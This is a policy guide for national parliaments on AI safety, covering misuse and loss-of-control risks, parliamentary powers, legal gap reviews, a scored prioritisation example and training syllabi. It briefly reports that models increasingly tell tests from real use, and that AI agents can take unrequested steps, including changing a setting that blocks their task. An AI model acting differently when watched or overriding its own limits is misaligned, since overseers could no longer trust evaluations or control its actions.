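# What national legislatures can do on AI safety in the short and medium term

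## What AI safety asks of a parliament

AI safety means preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Most of the worry today concerns general-purpose AI, which learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write text, produce computer code, make images or operate a computer on someone's behalf. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. Few countries have a frontier developer, so most parliaments, including those called congresses or national assemblies, will be dealing with systems built abroad.

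### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, documents the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and to make intimate images without consent. Criminal groups and attackers linked to states also use AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the weaknesses present in real software. There is little systematic data on how common the scams and images are.

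AI malfunctions cause harm that no one intended, such as when someone relies on an invented fact, faulty code or bad advice. AI agents increase the danger because they act on their own for a user, which leaves people less time to step in.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. *A Democratic Approach to Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety* (Read, 2023), a policy brief for members of parliament, quotes an illustration by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone asks a very powerful system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives every living person tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials. The system pursues the goal exactly as stated, without malice. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control but were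 improving in the relevant ones. They also found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so testing could miss a dangerous capability.

Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a kind of malfunction and add a category of systemic risks, such as job losses and people's growing reliance on AI. Parliaments have good reason to look at systemic risks too, but these go beyond AI safety in the sense used above.

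### Present harms or extreme risks first

Members who agree that AI can do serious harm still disagree about where to start, and the order matters because a committee has limited sitting days.

Those who want to start with present harms can point to victims in their own constituencies. The evidence on faked media is good, and a law can specify the offence, the offender and the remedy. Some also think the extreme risks are speculation. Read collects several such views from 2023. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought it premature to discuss making AI safe before anyone had a design for a system even as intelligent as a dog. His colleague Joelle Pineau objected that once people treat one outcome as infinitely bad, they can no longer discuss the others rationally. The Distributed AI Research Institute, a research group critical of the industry, holds that talk of catastrophe draws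 regulators' attention away from biased systems and exploited workers.

LeCun's argument has aged less well than the Institute's. It rested on how little AI could do, and by the end of 2025 leading systems were passing professional licensing exams in law and medicine. The Institute's argument still has force because it concerns attention, which is scarce however capable AI becomes.

The case for starting with extreme risks is that some harms cannot be undone. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Some developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and nobody can recall. If a parliament waits for proof of an extreme risk, that proof may come only when the harm occurs. The weak point of this argument is the evidence,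 much of which comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, now has these risks on its agenda. *Extreme risks from AI*, a 2026 IPU webinar, lists four areas: offensive cyber capabilities, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation on a scale that undermines elections, and loss of control over highly autonomous systems. It argues that setting the limit of acceptable risk is a job for elected members as much as for engineers, because it requires a judgement about what a society will tolerate.

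Read connects the camps' concerns by arguing that if AI damages elections and public trust now, democracies will lose the means to control frontier AI later, so near-term harms deserve immediate attention for the sake of the long-term ones too. The argument is persuasive, but it does not settle how a committee should divide its time. In practice the camps differ more over emphasis than over measures. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, would cover both a wave of voice-cloning fraud and a near miss with a dangerous model. At the IPU's April 2026 assembly, Canadian member Michelle Rempel Garner raised intimate deepfakes, lost entry-level jobs and large cyber risks in a single speech, according to the Turkish news report *PAB 152. Genel Kurulu'nda "Yapay Zeka Konusunda Parlamenter Yetkinin Uygulanması" oturumu yapıldı* (Aydın, 2026).

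### Five powers

A parliament has five powers that bear on all this, and none of them requires a new institution.

Every parliament can pass laws that revise liability rules, so that a person harmed by an AI system can hold someone legally responsible.

A parliament carries out oversight by checking government, public bodies and companies through questions, hearings, inquiries, budgets and audits. This can begin long before there is any AI law. The IPU's tracker *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) reports that in March 2025, members of Burkina Faso's Transitional Legislative Assembly had the digital minister explain the country's progress and problems with AI, before the government's bill on digital policy had reached them.

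A parliament controls public money, so its members can ask whether the regulator responsible for supervising AI has the budget and staff to do so. Without funding, the regulator cannot carry out the duties the law gives it. Read's advice on this point, published by WFD, also covers audit bodies and safety research.

A parliament represents the public. Its committees can take evidence from people affected by AI who would never write to a ministry, and Read wants members to seek out vulnerable groups first. A special committee of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has held public hearings on AI since June 2025.

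Finally, in most systems, parliament approves treaties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, has drawn up one on AI. Before approving such a treaty, members can ask which ministry will carry it out and how the work will be funded. Afterwards, they can check whether the ministry did the work.

### A country without frontier developers

A sceptical finance minister may object that none of this matters in a country where nobody trains frontier AI. The objection is serious, because a licensing law for frontier developers would bind no one in such a country. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, which keeps most countries out. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests largely dictate the speed and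 direction of AI. Read concedes that certain legal powers will only be useful in countries with advanced AI sectors.

But the harm happens where people use the systems, and there the parliament does have a hold:

- **Deployment.** It can decide what hospitals, police forces, banks and schools may use AI for, and on what conditions. One of the bills before Costa Rica's Legislative Assembly would require an impact assessment before anyone uses a high-risk system.
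- **Public procurement.** The state buys software. It can refuse to buy a system without test results, and write duties into the contract.
- **Liability.** Courts can make a local bank or clinic pay for harm that its AI system causes, whoever trained the model. The bank will then press its supplier.
- **Incident reporting.** An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or does something serious that its operators did not intend. A parliament can oblige operators in the country to report incidents, and without such a duty the government may learn of them from the newspapers.
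- **Market access.** It can keep a product off the market until the seller meets set conditions.
- **The country's vote abroad.** Small states have a vote on international rules, and members can ask ministers how they mean to use it.

These tools differ in strength. Procurement and liability work in a market of any size, since the buyer and the defendant are both in the country. The leverage from controlling market access depends heavily on how much the market is worth. The European Union can set conditions that companies will meet to keep selling there, but a company may leave a country of two million people instead, while people there keep using the product through foreign accounts.

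A country without frontier developers cannot inspect or halt a training run in another country. It cannot recall an open-weight model, and its liability law comes too late if somebody abroad uses AI to help make a pathogen. The remaining way to address those risks is through international action. In *Annex B* of the brief, Read calls national regulation important but insufficient, because companies develop a system in one country and deploy it in another. In November 2026 members of the European Parliament called for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. States would still have to sign such an agreement, and parliaments would have to approve it.

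### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast law and institutions can follow. Suppose that, in a parliament with a five-year term, a committee needs six months for an inquiry, the government's lawyers need six months to draft a bill, and parliament needs nine months to pass it. Regulators and companies then get a year to prepare before the commencement date, the day on which a provision of an act begins to apply. The whole process takes 33 months, more than half the term. Bengio and colleagues point out that only three years before they wrote, general-purpose systems could not reliably pass a professional licensing exam or write working software from a simple prompt, and that leading ones now do both. The act in the example would apply to systems quite unlike those the committee had asked about.

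Besides speed, parliaments have to deal with capabilities that can appear during and after deployment, as Read notes, and with companies that know far more about their systems than members do. This leaves parliaments vulnerable to blind spots and regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave people exposed. Parliaments have long-standing tools that help with this. An act can leave detail to secondary legislation, which ministers or regulators make under powers the act gives them and can change without a new bill. This also moves decisions from members to ministers. A review clause requires a report on how the act works by a set date. A sunset clause ends a law or power on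 a set date unless parliament renews it. In post-legislative scrutiny, parliament itself later checks whether the government implemented the act and whether the act did what it was meant to do. A question to a minister takes only days or weeks, which is one reason to start with oversight.

### Two time horizons

Read wrote his brief for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), a British body that supports parliaments abroad, in time for the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He sorts what a parliament can do into a short term, within the next year, and a medium term, from one to five years. In the short term he would have parliaments:

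- train members through workshops with experts, industry and civil society, and brief them on other countries' rules
- support cross-party groups on AI (voluntary groups of members from several parties, without formal committee powers) and put AI into the workplans of existing committees
- consult the public, and help members find the marginalised groups that AI may affect most
- give parliamentary staff access to outside expertise
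- send members to international meetings on AI, and have them pass on what they learn.

The medium-term actions are slower or cost more:

- consider a specialised committee or sub-committee on AI, and require committees to review AI policy and law regularly
- hire staff with AI expertise or borrow it through partnerships, and set up a unit to support members
- run public education on AI's benefits and risks
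- try new forms of public engagement, such as citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people work out policy proposals together
- use AI in parliament's own work.

This is a sensible list and a first statement of the subject. Read gives no evidence that any of the actions improved a law or prevented a harm, though hardly any existed in 2023. He also doesn't estimate their costs. Neither list includes passing an AI law, checking a budget or commissioning an audit. The brief covers lawmaking and budgets elsewhere but gives no dates for them. The last medium-term item may make a parliament more efficient but has little to do with AI safety.

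The EU's AI Act has since taken effect, in August 2024, and governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks. The Inter-Parliamentary Union adopted a resolution on AI, democracy and human rights in October 2024, and parliamentarians agreed the Kuala Lumpur Declaration on responsible AI in November 2025. The UN Development Programme's *Parliaments at the heart of governing responsible AI* describes the agency's training for parliaments in Armenia and Uruguay, the kind of help Read had asked for. In July 2026 a UN panel of 40 scientists and experts published its first preliminary report, and governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

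Parliaments' capacity has changed less. An IPU (2026) committee motion from April acknowledges that many parliaments have significant difficulty keeping up. The difficulty is worst in low-resource parliaments, which have few research staff and little money of their own, and depend heavily on government or donors for information. IPU (2026) reports that speakers at the Geneva meetings asked the international system for technical advice and research support, much as Read had three years earlier.

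The IPU's tracker listed parliamentary action on AI in 37 countries in June 2025, 57 in December 2025 and 68 in its update of 25 May 2026, a little over a third of the 188 national parliaments the IPU counts worldwide. Some of the rise probably comes from the IPU learning of older activity, since it began compiling the data only in February 2025 and relies on parliaments for information.

The figure counts activity but doesn't measure its effect. The total includes a seminar on AI and cybercrime in Algeria, three bills under discussion in Costa Rica and a deepfake law that Cyprus adopted in March 2026. It also includes a Colombian bill on tax incentives for companies that train their employees in AI, which is not about safety. The IPU says that most parliaments are still working out how to organise their engagement. A member can use the tracker to find a precedent from a country of similar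 size, but would have to ask that country's parliament whether the measure worked.

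## Taking stock of risks, laws and capacity

Before a parliament borrows a bill or a committee design from abroad, it needs to find out what its own country lacks. It can do this with a stocktake, made up of three lists: where AI already affects the country or could do serious harm there, which existing laws apply and what they don't cover, and what resources parliament itself has. Two or three staff can finish the lists in about three months. They don't need a technical background, but they need an expert to call when a supplier's answer makes no sense.

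Three months is a tight schedule. According to the IPU tracker, an Australian joint committee took five months, from September 2024 to February 2025, to inquire into public bodies' use of AI, which is only part of the first list. Three months is enough if staff collect what others already know and leave hearings and audits for later.

### Where AI could do harm

The first list needs at least five headings: public services, banks, power, elections and cyberattack. Some entries will be systems an organisation has bought, such as software that sorts benefit claims. Others will be dangers that exist even if nobody in the country has bought an AI system, such as a recording in a candidate's cloned voice released the night before a vote. For each entry, staff record who runs the system or would have to respond, who supplied it, what happens if it fails and who would notice.

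The obvious first step is to send every ministry the same short letter. A draft resolution in Argentina's Congress is a good model because it requests details that a minister can't supply with a strategy document: the structure, objectives and main technologies of the security ministry's new AI unit. But ministries may not know what AI they use. The Australian committee found that departments adopted AI inconsistently and were not open enough about decisions involving algorithms. Staff should therefore also write to the bank regulator, the grid operator, the electoral commission and the national cybersecurity team, and search public tender records.

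Some of this work may already have been done. Governments in more than 80 countries have used UNESCO's method for assessing national readiness for AI, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Austria's parliament commissioned a monitoring report on AI, which in November 2024 warned of modified malicious code and of fraud tailored to each victim, both of which cross borders easily.

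Extreme risks need entries too, even in a country without a frontier developer. There, legislators can usefully ask who would receive a warning about a dangerous model or a large attack, and what they would do next. Speakers at the conference the Kenyan delegation attended thought few governments could manage a large AI-driven crisis, though companies often have technical response teams.

### Which laws already apply

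The second list is the legal gap review, for which staff go through existing acts one by one. The IPU's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026), a summary of a May webinar, recommends that parliaments map where existing laws apply, where those laws fall short and where new ones are needed. The limits below are common, but a lawyer has to check each one against the wording of the country's own laws.

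| Law | What it usually covers | Where it often stops |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Personal data that a bank or ministry feeds into a system | Systems that use no personal data, such as grid control |
| Cybercrime | Breaking into a computer, with or without AI | Faked voices and images made without any break-in |
| Consumer protection | False claims by a seller | Services that the state provides |
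| Product safety | Physical goods with AI inside | Software that a company sells or rents on its own |
| Liability | Harm that a victim can trace to someone's fault | Victims who cannot see how the system worked |
| Procurement | How a ministry chooses and pays a supplier | Tests before purchase, and access to records afterwards |

South Africa's parliamentary committee on communications found that two existing acts, on personal information and cybercrime, were not written with AI in mind. They leave gaps on algorithmic bias, automated decisions and synthetic content. The committee intends to amend older legislation, notably the Electronic Communications Act.

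Several countries have begun with their criminal law. IPU reports that Chile raised penalties by up to 50% for psychological violence against women committed with technologies such as deepfakes. Colombia increased its penalties for identity fraud using AI, and Bahrain's upper house received a bill to add deepfakes to the cybercrime law. Gaps in criminal law are the easiest to see because there is an offender and a victim. Staff who review only criminal law will miss malfunctions, in which often nobody has committed a crime.

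The review also needs a column for enforcement, because there is still a gap if an act covers a system but the regulator has no one who can examine it. Ireland has made 15 sector regulators responsible for applying the EU's AI Act in their own fields, with a central office to support them. Its parliamentary committee on AI has already recommended strengthening those regulators.

### What parliament itself has

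The third list, of the legislature's own capacity, is short and can be embarrassing. It records how many members have had real training, whether any staff researcher can understand a technical report, what powers the committees have and how much money they can spend. The exact powers matter because a committee that can summon ministers but only invite companies will have trouble getting answers from a supplier.

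The IPU's Maturity Framework for AI in Parliaments can help with part of this stocktaking. According to the Parliament of Kenya, it places a parliament on one of six levels in four areas: governance, technical capacity, organisational capability and democratic impact. But it covers how a parliament uses AI in its own work, so a parliament could do well on it and still have nobody able to question a minister about AI and the electricity grid.

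The list should include parliament's own use of AI, because members and staff are probably using it already. Beatriz Rey, who writes a newsletter on modernising parliaments, cites preliminary survey data in which 88% of parliaments reported using AI. She also describes officials' discussion of "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff and members use without approval (Rey 2026, *From Shadow to Institutional AI*). They will report more of this use in an anonymous questionnaire than in a formal one. The final survey covered 118 chambers in 89 countries and found that accountability for AI in parliaments "remains largely unaddressed" (quoted in Rey 2026, *Governance, Data, Technology*). Staff should therefore also record who answers for mistakes when parliament uses AI.

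Low-resource parliaments can ask for outside help with this list. UNDP, for example, has carried out digital readiness assessments in Thailand.

### The Kuala Lumpur Declaration and its follow-up

Staff who need a mandate for all this may find that their own parliament's delegation has endorsed one. More than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries met in Malaysia from 28 to 30 November 2025 and agreed the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025). The Parliament of Malaysia convened the meeting with the IPU, UNDP and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA), which links 180 parliaments and legislatures. The 13 recommendations fall into four groups:

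- **Taking stock (1, 7 and 8):** assess parliament's own readiness, review existing laws such as data protection and cybersecurity, and hold government to account for its national AI strategy.
- **Building capacity (4, 5, 6 and 11):** train members and staff, find sources of expertise, create or strengthen oversight bodies, and use AI responsibly in parliament.
- **Politics and the public (2, 3 and 9):** agree rules between parties on AI in political life, hold national dialogues, and inquire into gender bias.
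- **Working with others (10, 12 and 13):** join international talks, exchange experience with other parliaments, and help design a shared AI platform for parliaments.

Recommendation 1 closely matches the third list, and Recommendation 7 closely matches the second. Recommendation 8 is the closest to the first, but it covers skills, infrastructure, data governance and progress on the strategy. None of the 13 recommendations calls for a parliament to list where AI could do serious harm in its country, although the preamble calls for red lines for AI. A parliament could therefore follow every recommendation and learn how ready its country is to use AI, but not how exposed it is to serious harm.

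Thirteen tasks are also too many for a small staff. The IPU's April committee motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), asks parliaments to pick urgent areas that fit their national priorities.

The Declaration asked every parliament for a progress update by 1 June 2026 and the organisers for a status report by 1 August. The organisers do not appear to have published the report. In mid-November the IPU's *Artificial intelligence* page showed new publications on extreme risks and children's rights, but no status report. The CPA's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026), written after the July meetings, mentions the Declaration but not a report. The closest document is UNDP's *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, an October guidance note on parliaments' main concerns, their first actions and the support they need, but UNDP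 does not present it as the status report.

Without that report, outsiders cannot easily compare what the 65 countries did. A member can still ask the Speaker whether parliament sent its update by 1 June and request a copy.

Kenya provides an example of follow-up. Its delegation of two members and two officials reported to parliament in February 2026, less than three months after the conference. The Parliament of Kenya report reproduces the Declaration's text, so any member can quote it to the leadership. It also records ten more concrete steps from the closing session. They include a baseline survey of AI use in government and parliament, covering skills and infrastructure gaps, and a review of existing laws to find where they need amending.

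The report ends weakly, because the delegation urges the two Houses to note the report and implement the conference's recommendations without naming anyone responsible or setting a date for any of them. In May a participant from Kenya's parliament told the IPU's webinar about the country's Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 and the difficulty of legislating neither too early nor too late. The survey and the legal review would be the natural way to judge when to legislate.

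A very small parliament can also follow up. The Legislative Assembly of Tonga sent to Kuala Lumpur a deputy clerk and an ICT officer, the kind of staff who would do a stocktake, and published a summary that includes both reporting dates.

### A worked example

A hypothetical parliament in a country with no frontier developer has 150 members, a five-year term, four research staff and one communications committee. At the start of the term, two researchers and the committee clerk each spend half their time on the stocktake for three months, a total of four and a half staff-months.

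Legislators find that the welfare ministry uses foreign software to flag suspicious benefit claims, and that no official has seen test results. Banks use AI to approve loans, and customers have lost money to callers using cloned voices. A foreign supplier can log in to the power grid's control software. Faked recordings circulated in the last election campaign. The national cybersecurity team has five people and no plan for a major attack.

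The data protection act covers benefit and loan records but gives nobody a right to an explanation. The cybercrime act does not cover cloned voices. The procurement act requires ministries to compare prices but does not require tests. No law requires anyone to report an AI incident.

Two members of parliament used to work in software, but no member has had training on AI. None of parliament's four researchers has a technical background. The communications committee can summon ministers but can only invite companies, and it can pay for one outside study a year.

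The staff pick six gaps and score each from 1 to 5 on severity, "can act alone" and "low cost". They score severity twice, once for the harm likely during this term and once for the worst plausible harm. "Can act alone" gets a 5 if parliament can close the gap by its own decision, and "low cost" gets a 5 if closing it takes only a little staff time. Every gap has two totals because each severity score is added separately to the other two scores.

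| Gap | Likely harm | Worst harm | Can act alone | Low cost | Total, likely harm | Total, worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits software without tests | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| No trained members or technical researcher | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| No remedy for cloned voices and images | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| No plan for a major AI emergency | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| No duty to report AI incidents | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
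| No government position on international AI rules | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Ranked by likely harm alone, the top three priorities are the benefits software, training and cloned voices, and the emergency plan is fourth. Ranking by worst-case harm alone moves the emergency plan to first place and cloned voices out of the top three.

Most members will want something in between. If *w* is the share of the severity score that comes from the worst harm, then severity = (1 − *w*) × likely harm + *w* × worst harm, and the emergency plan scores 9 + 4*w*. It ties with cloned voices when *w* is a quarter, with training when *w* is a half, and with the benefits software when *w* is three quarters. The benefits software and training stay in the top three whatever the weight, so the two camps in this parliament disagree about only one of the three places. Anyone who gives the worst harm more than a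 quarter of the weight should want that place to go to the emergency plan.

Members should set that weight, because it is a political judgement, and staff should show them both totals.

The scores are rough, and either camp could fairly object to them. A scale that stops at 5 gives a long blackout and an engineered pandemic the same score, which understates the extreme risks. But the worst-harm column ignores probability, so a member who imagines an extreme enough case can give almost any danger a 5. Scoring only what parliament can do alone also lowers the score of every danger that depends on other states. That is why the missing position on international rules comes last on likely harm. The committee should still ask the foreign minister about it, since a question would take little effort.

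This committee gives the worst case a weight of one fifth, so the original three priorities stand. By the end of month six, the chair must get the software's test results or the minister's written admission that there are none. The head of research must arrange a first training session by the same date. The committee clerk must report on the gap in the cybercrime act by the end of the first year, when the committee decides whether to seek an amendment. The five-year plan should cover how these steps fit into the rest of the term.

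### How a stocktake goes wrong

A risk list copied from abroad may discuss licensing frontier developers at length in a country that has none, and omit the dam that supplies half the electricity or the mobile payment service that most people use. Other countries' lists are useful for checking what staff have missed, after they have written their own.

Another bad sign is that every entry comes from the ministry, since officials have little reason to volunteer what went wrong. Governments keep some useful records, and IPU reports that Jordan tracks progress against its national AI strategy, but a strategy describes what the government intends. South Africa's government published a draft AI policy in early 2026 and withdrew it after public comments, some of which pointed out that sections were written with AI. Each serious entry should have at least one source outside the ministry, such as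 a regulator, a supplier's contract or a person whose claim the system refused.

The most common failure is probably the one in the Kenyan report, which gives no specific person a task or a deadline. Each gap needs a named office-holder responsible for it, rather than "Parliament" or "the government", and a date in the committee's calendar. The clerk should put unfinished items back on the agenda when the date passes.

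A parliament that can't spare four and a half staff-months can still do a shorter stocktake that works. One researcher spends four weeks writing to five bodies, checking the data protection, cybercrime and procurement acts, and listing parliament's own resources on one page. The committee skips the scoring and chooses three gaps in one meeting. This version will miss things, especially in liability law, but it should still give each gap an owner and a date.

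## Training members and staff

In the hypothetical parliament, no member has had training on AI, and the head of research has until the end of month six to arrange a first session. A single session takes a few weeks to set up, so that is plenty of time. A proper staff course will take most of the first year, since researchers must fit it around their other work. A programme that repeats after every election is a medium-term project.

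Participants in an IPU discussion of AI in parliaments concluded that gaps in training and knowledge and the need for cultural change hold parliaments back more than a lack of money does. This may be less true of parliaments without a training budget, but a first course mostly takes people's time.

### What each group should be able to do

AGORA, a web portal on parliamentary development, sums up the IPU's guidelines by how much people need to know: members need enough for oversight and lawmaking, and research staff need to know more about AI tools. Planning training around tasks is better, because a trainer can check at the end whether people can do them.

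Every member should be able to question ministers about specific AI systems. For example, a member could ask who tested the software that flags benefit claims, how many real claims they tested it on, and how many of the people it flagged had done nothing wrong. A minister can answer "Is the ministry's AI safe?" with a yes, but when asked how many, the minister has to give a number or admit that there isn't one.

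Members of the committee that covers AI need to know how to test a company's safety claims. Suppose a supplier tells them that its fraud software is 95% accurate, meaning that it flags 95% of fraudulent claims and clears 95% of honest ones. If 1,000 out of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, the software flags 950 of those and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones. About 84% of the people it flags have therefore done nothing wrong, even though the supplier's figure is correct. The committee should ask what the ministry using the software does to the 4,950 people wrongly flagged.

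Researchers and clerks have to read evaluation reports and draft questions from them. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused all 300 dangerous requests in a test. By a statistical rule of thumb, the highest plausible failure rate is 3 divided by the number of tests, here 1%. If users make 100,000 such requests a year, the model could answer as many as 1,000 of them. This estimate assumes that the test requests resembled the ones attackers use, so a researcher should ask who wrote the 300 requests and whether anyone tried to get round the refusals.

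Legal drafters need to define the systems an act regulates. If they define them by technique, for example as "machine learning", the act will cover spam filters and may miss a program with handwritten rules that rejects benefit claims. A definition by use, such as software that a public body uses to decide a person's claim, avoids both mistakes. This doesn't work for general-purpose models, which have no fixed use and need a separate definition. In many countries the drafters work for the justice ministry, so parliament has to invite them to the course.

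### A syllabus by hours

The hours below are a starting point, to adjust after the first course. Committee members' 12 hours include the three that every member gets.

| Topic | All members | Committee members | Researchers and clerks | Legal drafters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How models are built | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 2 |
| What evaluations show and miss | 0.5 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| The main risks | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 2 |
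| What AI agents do unprompted | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Existing laws | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Practice | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 12 | 40 | 16 |

The session on how models are built can be short for members. A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text, using an enormous amount of writing. It then trains the model further on people's ratings and on tasks that a computer can mark, and finally connects it to tools such as a web browser. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, so the developer often can't explain a particular answer. Members who understand this will know to ask for test results rather than for "the algorithm".

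Staff spend the most training hours on evaluations because companies will cite them most. Testers can show that a model can do something dangerous, but showing that it can't is much harder. A result applies only to the version, language and settings they tested, and the company may change the model the next month. Staff should also learn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues found.

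When teaching the main risks, trainers can start from the country's own stocktake. The reading list *AI policy resources* includes the MIT AI Risk Repository, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and a 2023 handbook for parliaments on disinformation and synthetic media. The IPU has also published an issue brief on parliaments and extreme risks.

Because an AI agent chooses its own steps, it may open files that nobody mentioned, send messages or change a setting that blocks its task. The best way to teach this is with a demonstration. The trainer sets up a mailbox of invented messages and asks an agent to arrange a committee hearing. The group then reads the log and marks every step that nobody requested. If the agent takes no such steps, the trainer can use a real case from the OECD's monitor.

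In the practice hearing, someone plays a company's policy director, using a script that contains one evasive answer and one true but misleading figure. Committee members have to find out why the figure is misleading, using questions the researchers wrote. The session should be private, because members won't risk looking ignorant in front of rivals and journalists. Legislative drafters spend their practice hours testing a definition on ten real products from the stocktake.

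### Choosing a format

The costs below are rough estimates for the hypothetical parliament.

| Format | Cost | Reach | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular email | Two hours of a researcher's time a week | All 150 members, if they read it | No practice |
| One-to-one briefing | Six weeks of one researcher's time | All 150 members | Covers one bill or issue |
| Short course | One or two days, an outside trainer and a room | About 20 people at a time | People forget skills they don't use |
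| Fellow or secondee | One salary for six to twelve months | One committee and the research staff | The knowledge may leave with the fellow |
| Continuing programme | One day of staff time a week, plus speakers | Staff first, then returning members | Easy to cut when money is short |

The six-week figure comes from an experiment in a US state legislature (Zelizer 2018, *Legislating while Learning*). A single staffer asked 76 legislators for a meeting, all of them agreed, and within three weeks the staffer had briefed 74 of them in person, a higher attendance rate than most courses get. The legislature had part-time members and little staff support, much like a low-resource parliament.

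Email is cheaper still. In a trial of the SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement (SCOPE), researchers sent US state legislators up to 75 short research summaries between March 2020 and March 2021. Those legislators then used more research-based language in their public posts. Using such language in a post is much easier than asking a good question in committee, so email works best as a reminder between sessions.

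A fellow, or an expert on loan from a university or regulator, can sit with the parliament's researchers and help them read technical documents. The parliament should have these experts write guides before they leave, so that it doesn't have to start again. A permanent expert unit avoids this problem but costs much more.

### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

The IPU's *Building AI literacy in parliaments* (2026) describes how Zambia's National Assembly trained its members and staff. The Assembly began by surveying all of them. Of those who answered, 59% said they understood the ethical issues around AI, 47% said they understood the privacy concerns, and 92% wanted continuous training. The Assembly then gave different courses to members, administrative staff and IT staff. It also held a two-day workshop with the National Institute of Public Administration and South Africa's University of Pretoria.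 Enthusiastic members and staff became "digital champions", who tried out new tools and persuaded colleagues to use them.

Zambia's outside trainers had also run the survey, so they knew before the workshop what people misunderstood. In a written answer in the same IPU document, Christoph Konrath of Austria's parliament argued that outsiders can't provide training suited to a particular parliament because they don't understand its practices. A small parliament can address this by pairing an outside expert with a clerk who knows how its committees actually work.

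Austria's parliament counts AI training as professional development. More than two thirds of its staff have completed the basic course, which covers what AI can and can't do, the law, and responsible use, and about 15% take part in peer groups. Canada's House of Commons is planning a course for members and political staff on the risks of using AI, and will later add it to the induction for new members.

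Fewer examples come from Latin America and small states. Chile's Senate holds an annual event on science and the future, Congreso Futuro, and the 2025 edition had several sessions on AI, according to the IPU. In January 2026, Cyprus's House of Representatives hosted a conference of parliamentarians and experts on AI. Events like these give members contacts and ideas but don't teach them to read an evaluation report.

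Most of this training teaches people to use AI well in parliament. That is worth teaching but, like the IPU's Maturity Framework, it doesn't prepare members to question a minister. A parliament that already has a literacy course could add the hours on evaluations and practice hearings to it.

### What controlled trials found

The controlled trials below tested briefings and training for legislators and officials. None tested AI safety training, but they are still useful for choosing a format.

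Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, randomly assigned 96 US congressional offices to one of two kinds of help on child and family policy. Go-betweens asked one group of offices what they needed to know, then put them in touch with a team of researchers. The other group received only publicly available resources. About six months later, staff in the first group rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues than staff in the second did. The two groups did not differ in how valuable they found research for making specific decisions or justifying a position. In the first group, 23% more offices introduced bills that contained research-related language.

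These gains are modest, and the last one is hard to interpret. The coders counted a call for further study as research-related language, so a bill could qualify without being better. But the go-betweens mostly met staff rather than members, which suggests that a parliament can affect its bills through the people who help write them.

In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018), a staffer briefed each of 76 legislators on four bills, chosen at random for that legislator from 16 on military veterans. Legislators co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1% of the rest. One bill contained a drafting error, and legislators whose briefing pointed it out were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for that bill, although a result from one bill is weak evidence. Briefings mostly influenced legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's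 other bills, and Zelizer concludes that better information can increase polarisation. A briefing on extreme AI risks may likewise do little to persuade sceptics.

The longest training had the largest effects. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment with about 200 new senior civil servants at a training academy in Pakistan. A lottery determined whether each received a book on econometrics, the use of statistics to find causes, or a self-help book. Both groups wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, watched a lecture by their book's author and discussed it. In later exams on research methods and public policy, the econometrics group scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher, so its average member would have outscored roughly 69% to 79% of the other group.

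The officials also had to choose between deworming schoolchildren and building computer labs. After they read a randomised study that favoured deworming, the share of the econometrics group choosing it rose from 40% to 80%. In slides also called *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) found that the econometrics group was twice as likely to recommend funding for policies backed by randomised studies a year after the training.

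But the academy made the course compulsory and counted it towards the officials' final marks, which no one can do with elected members. A head of research can require staff to finish a course and can mark their work, so this result is a much better guide to training staff than to training members.

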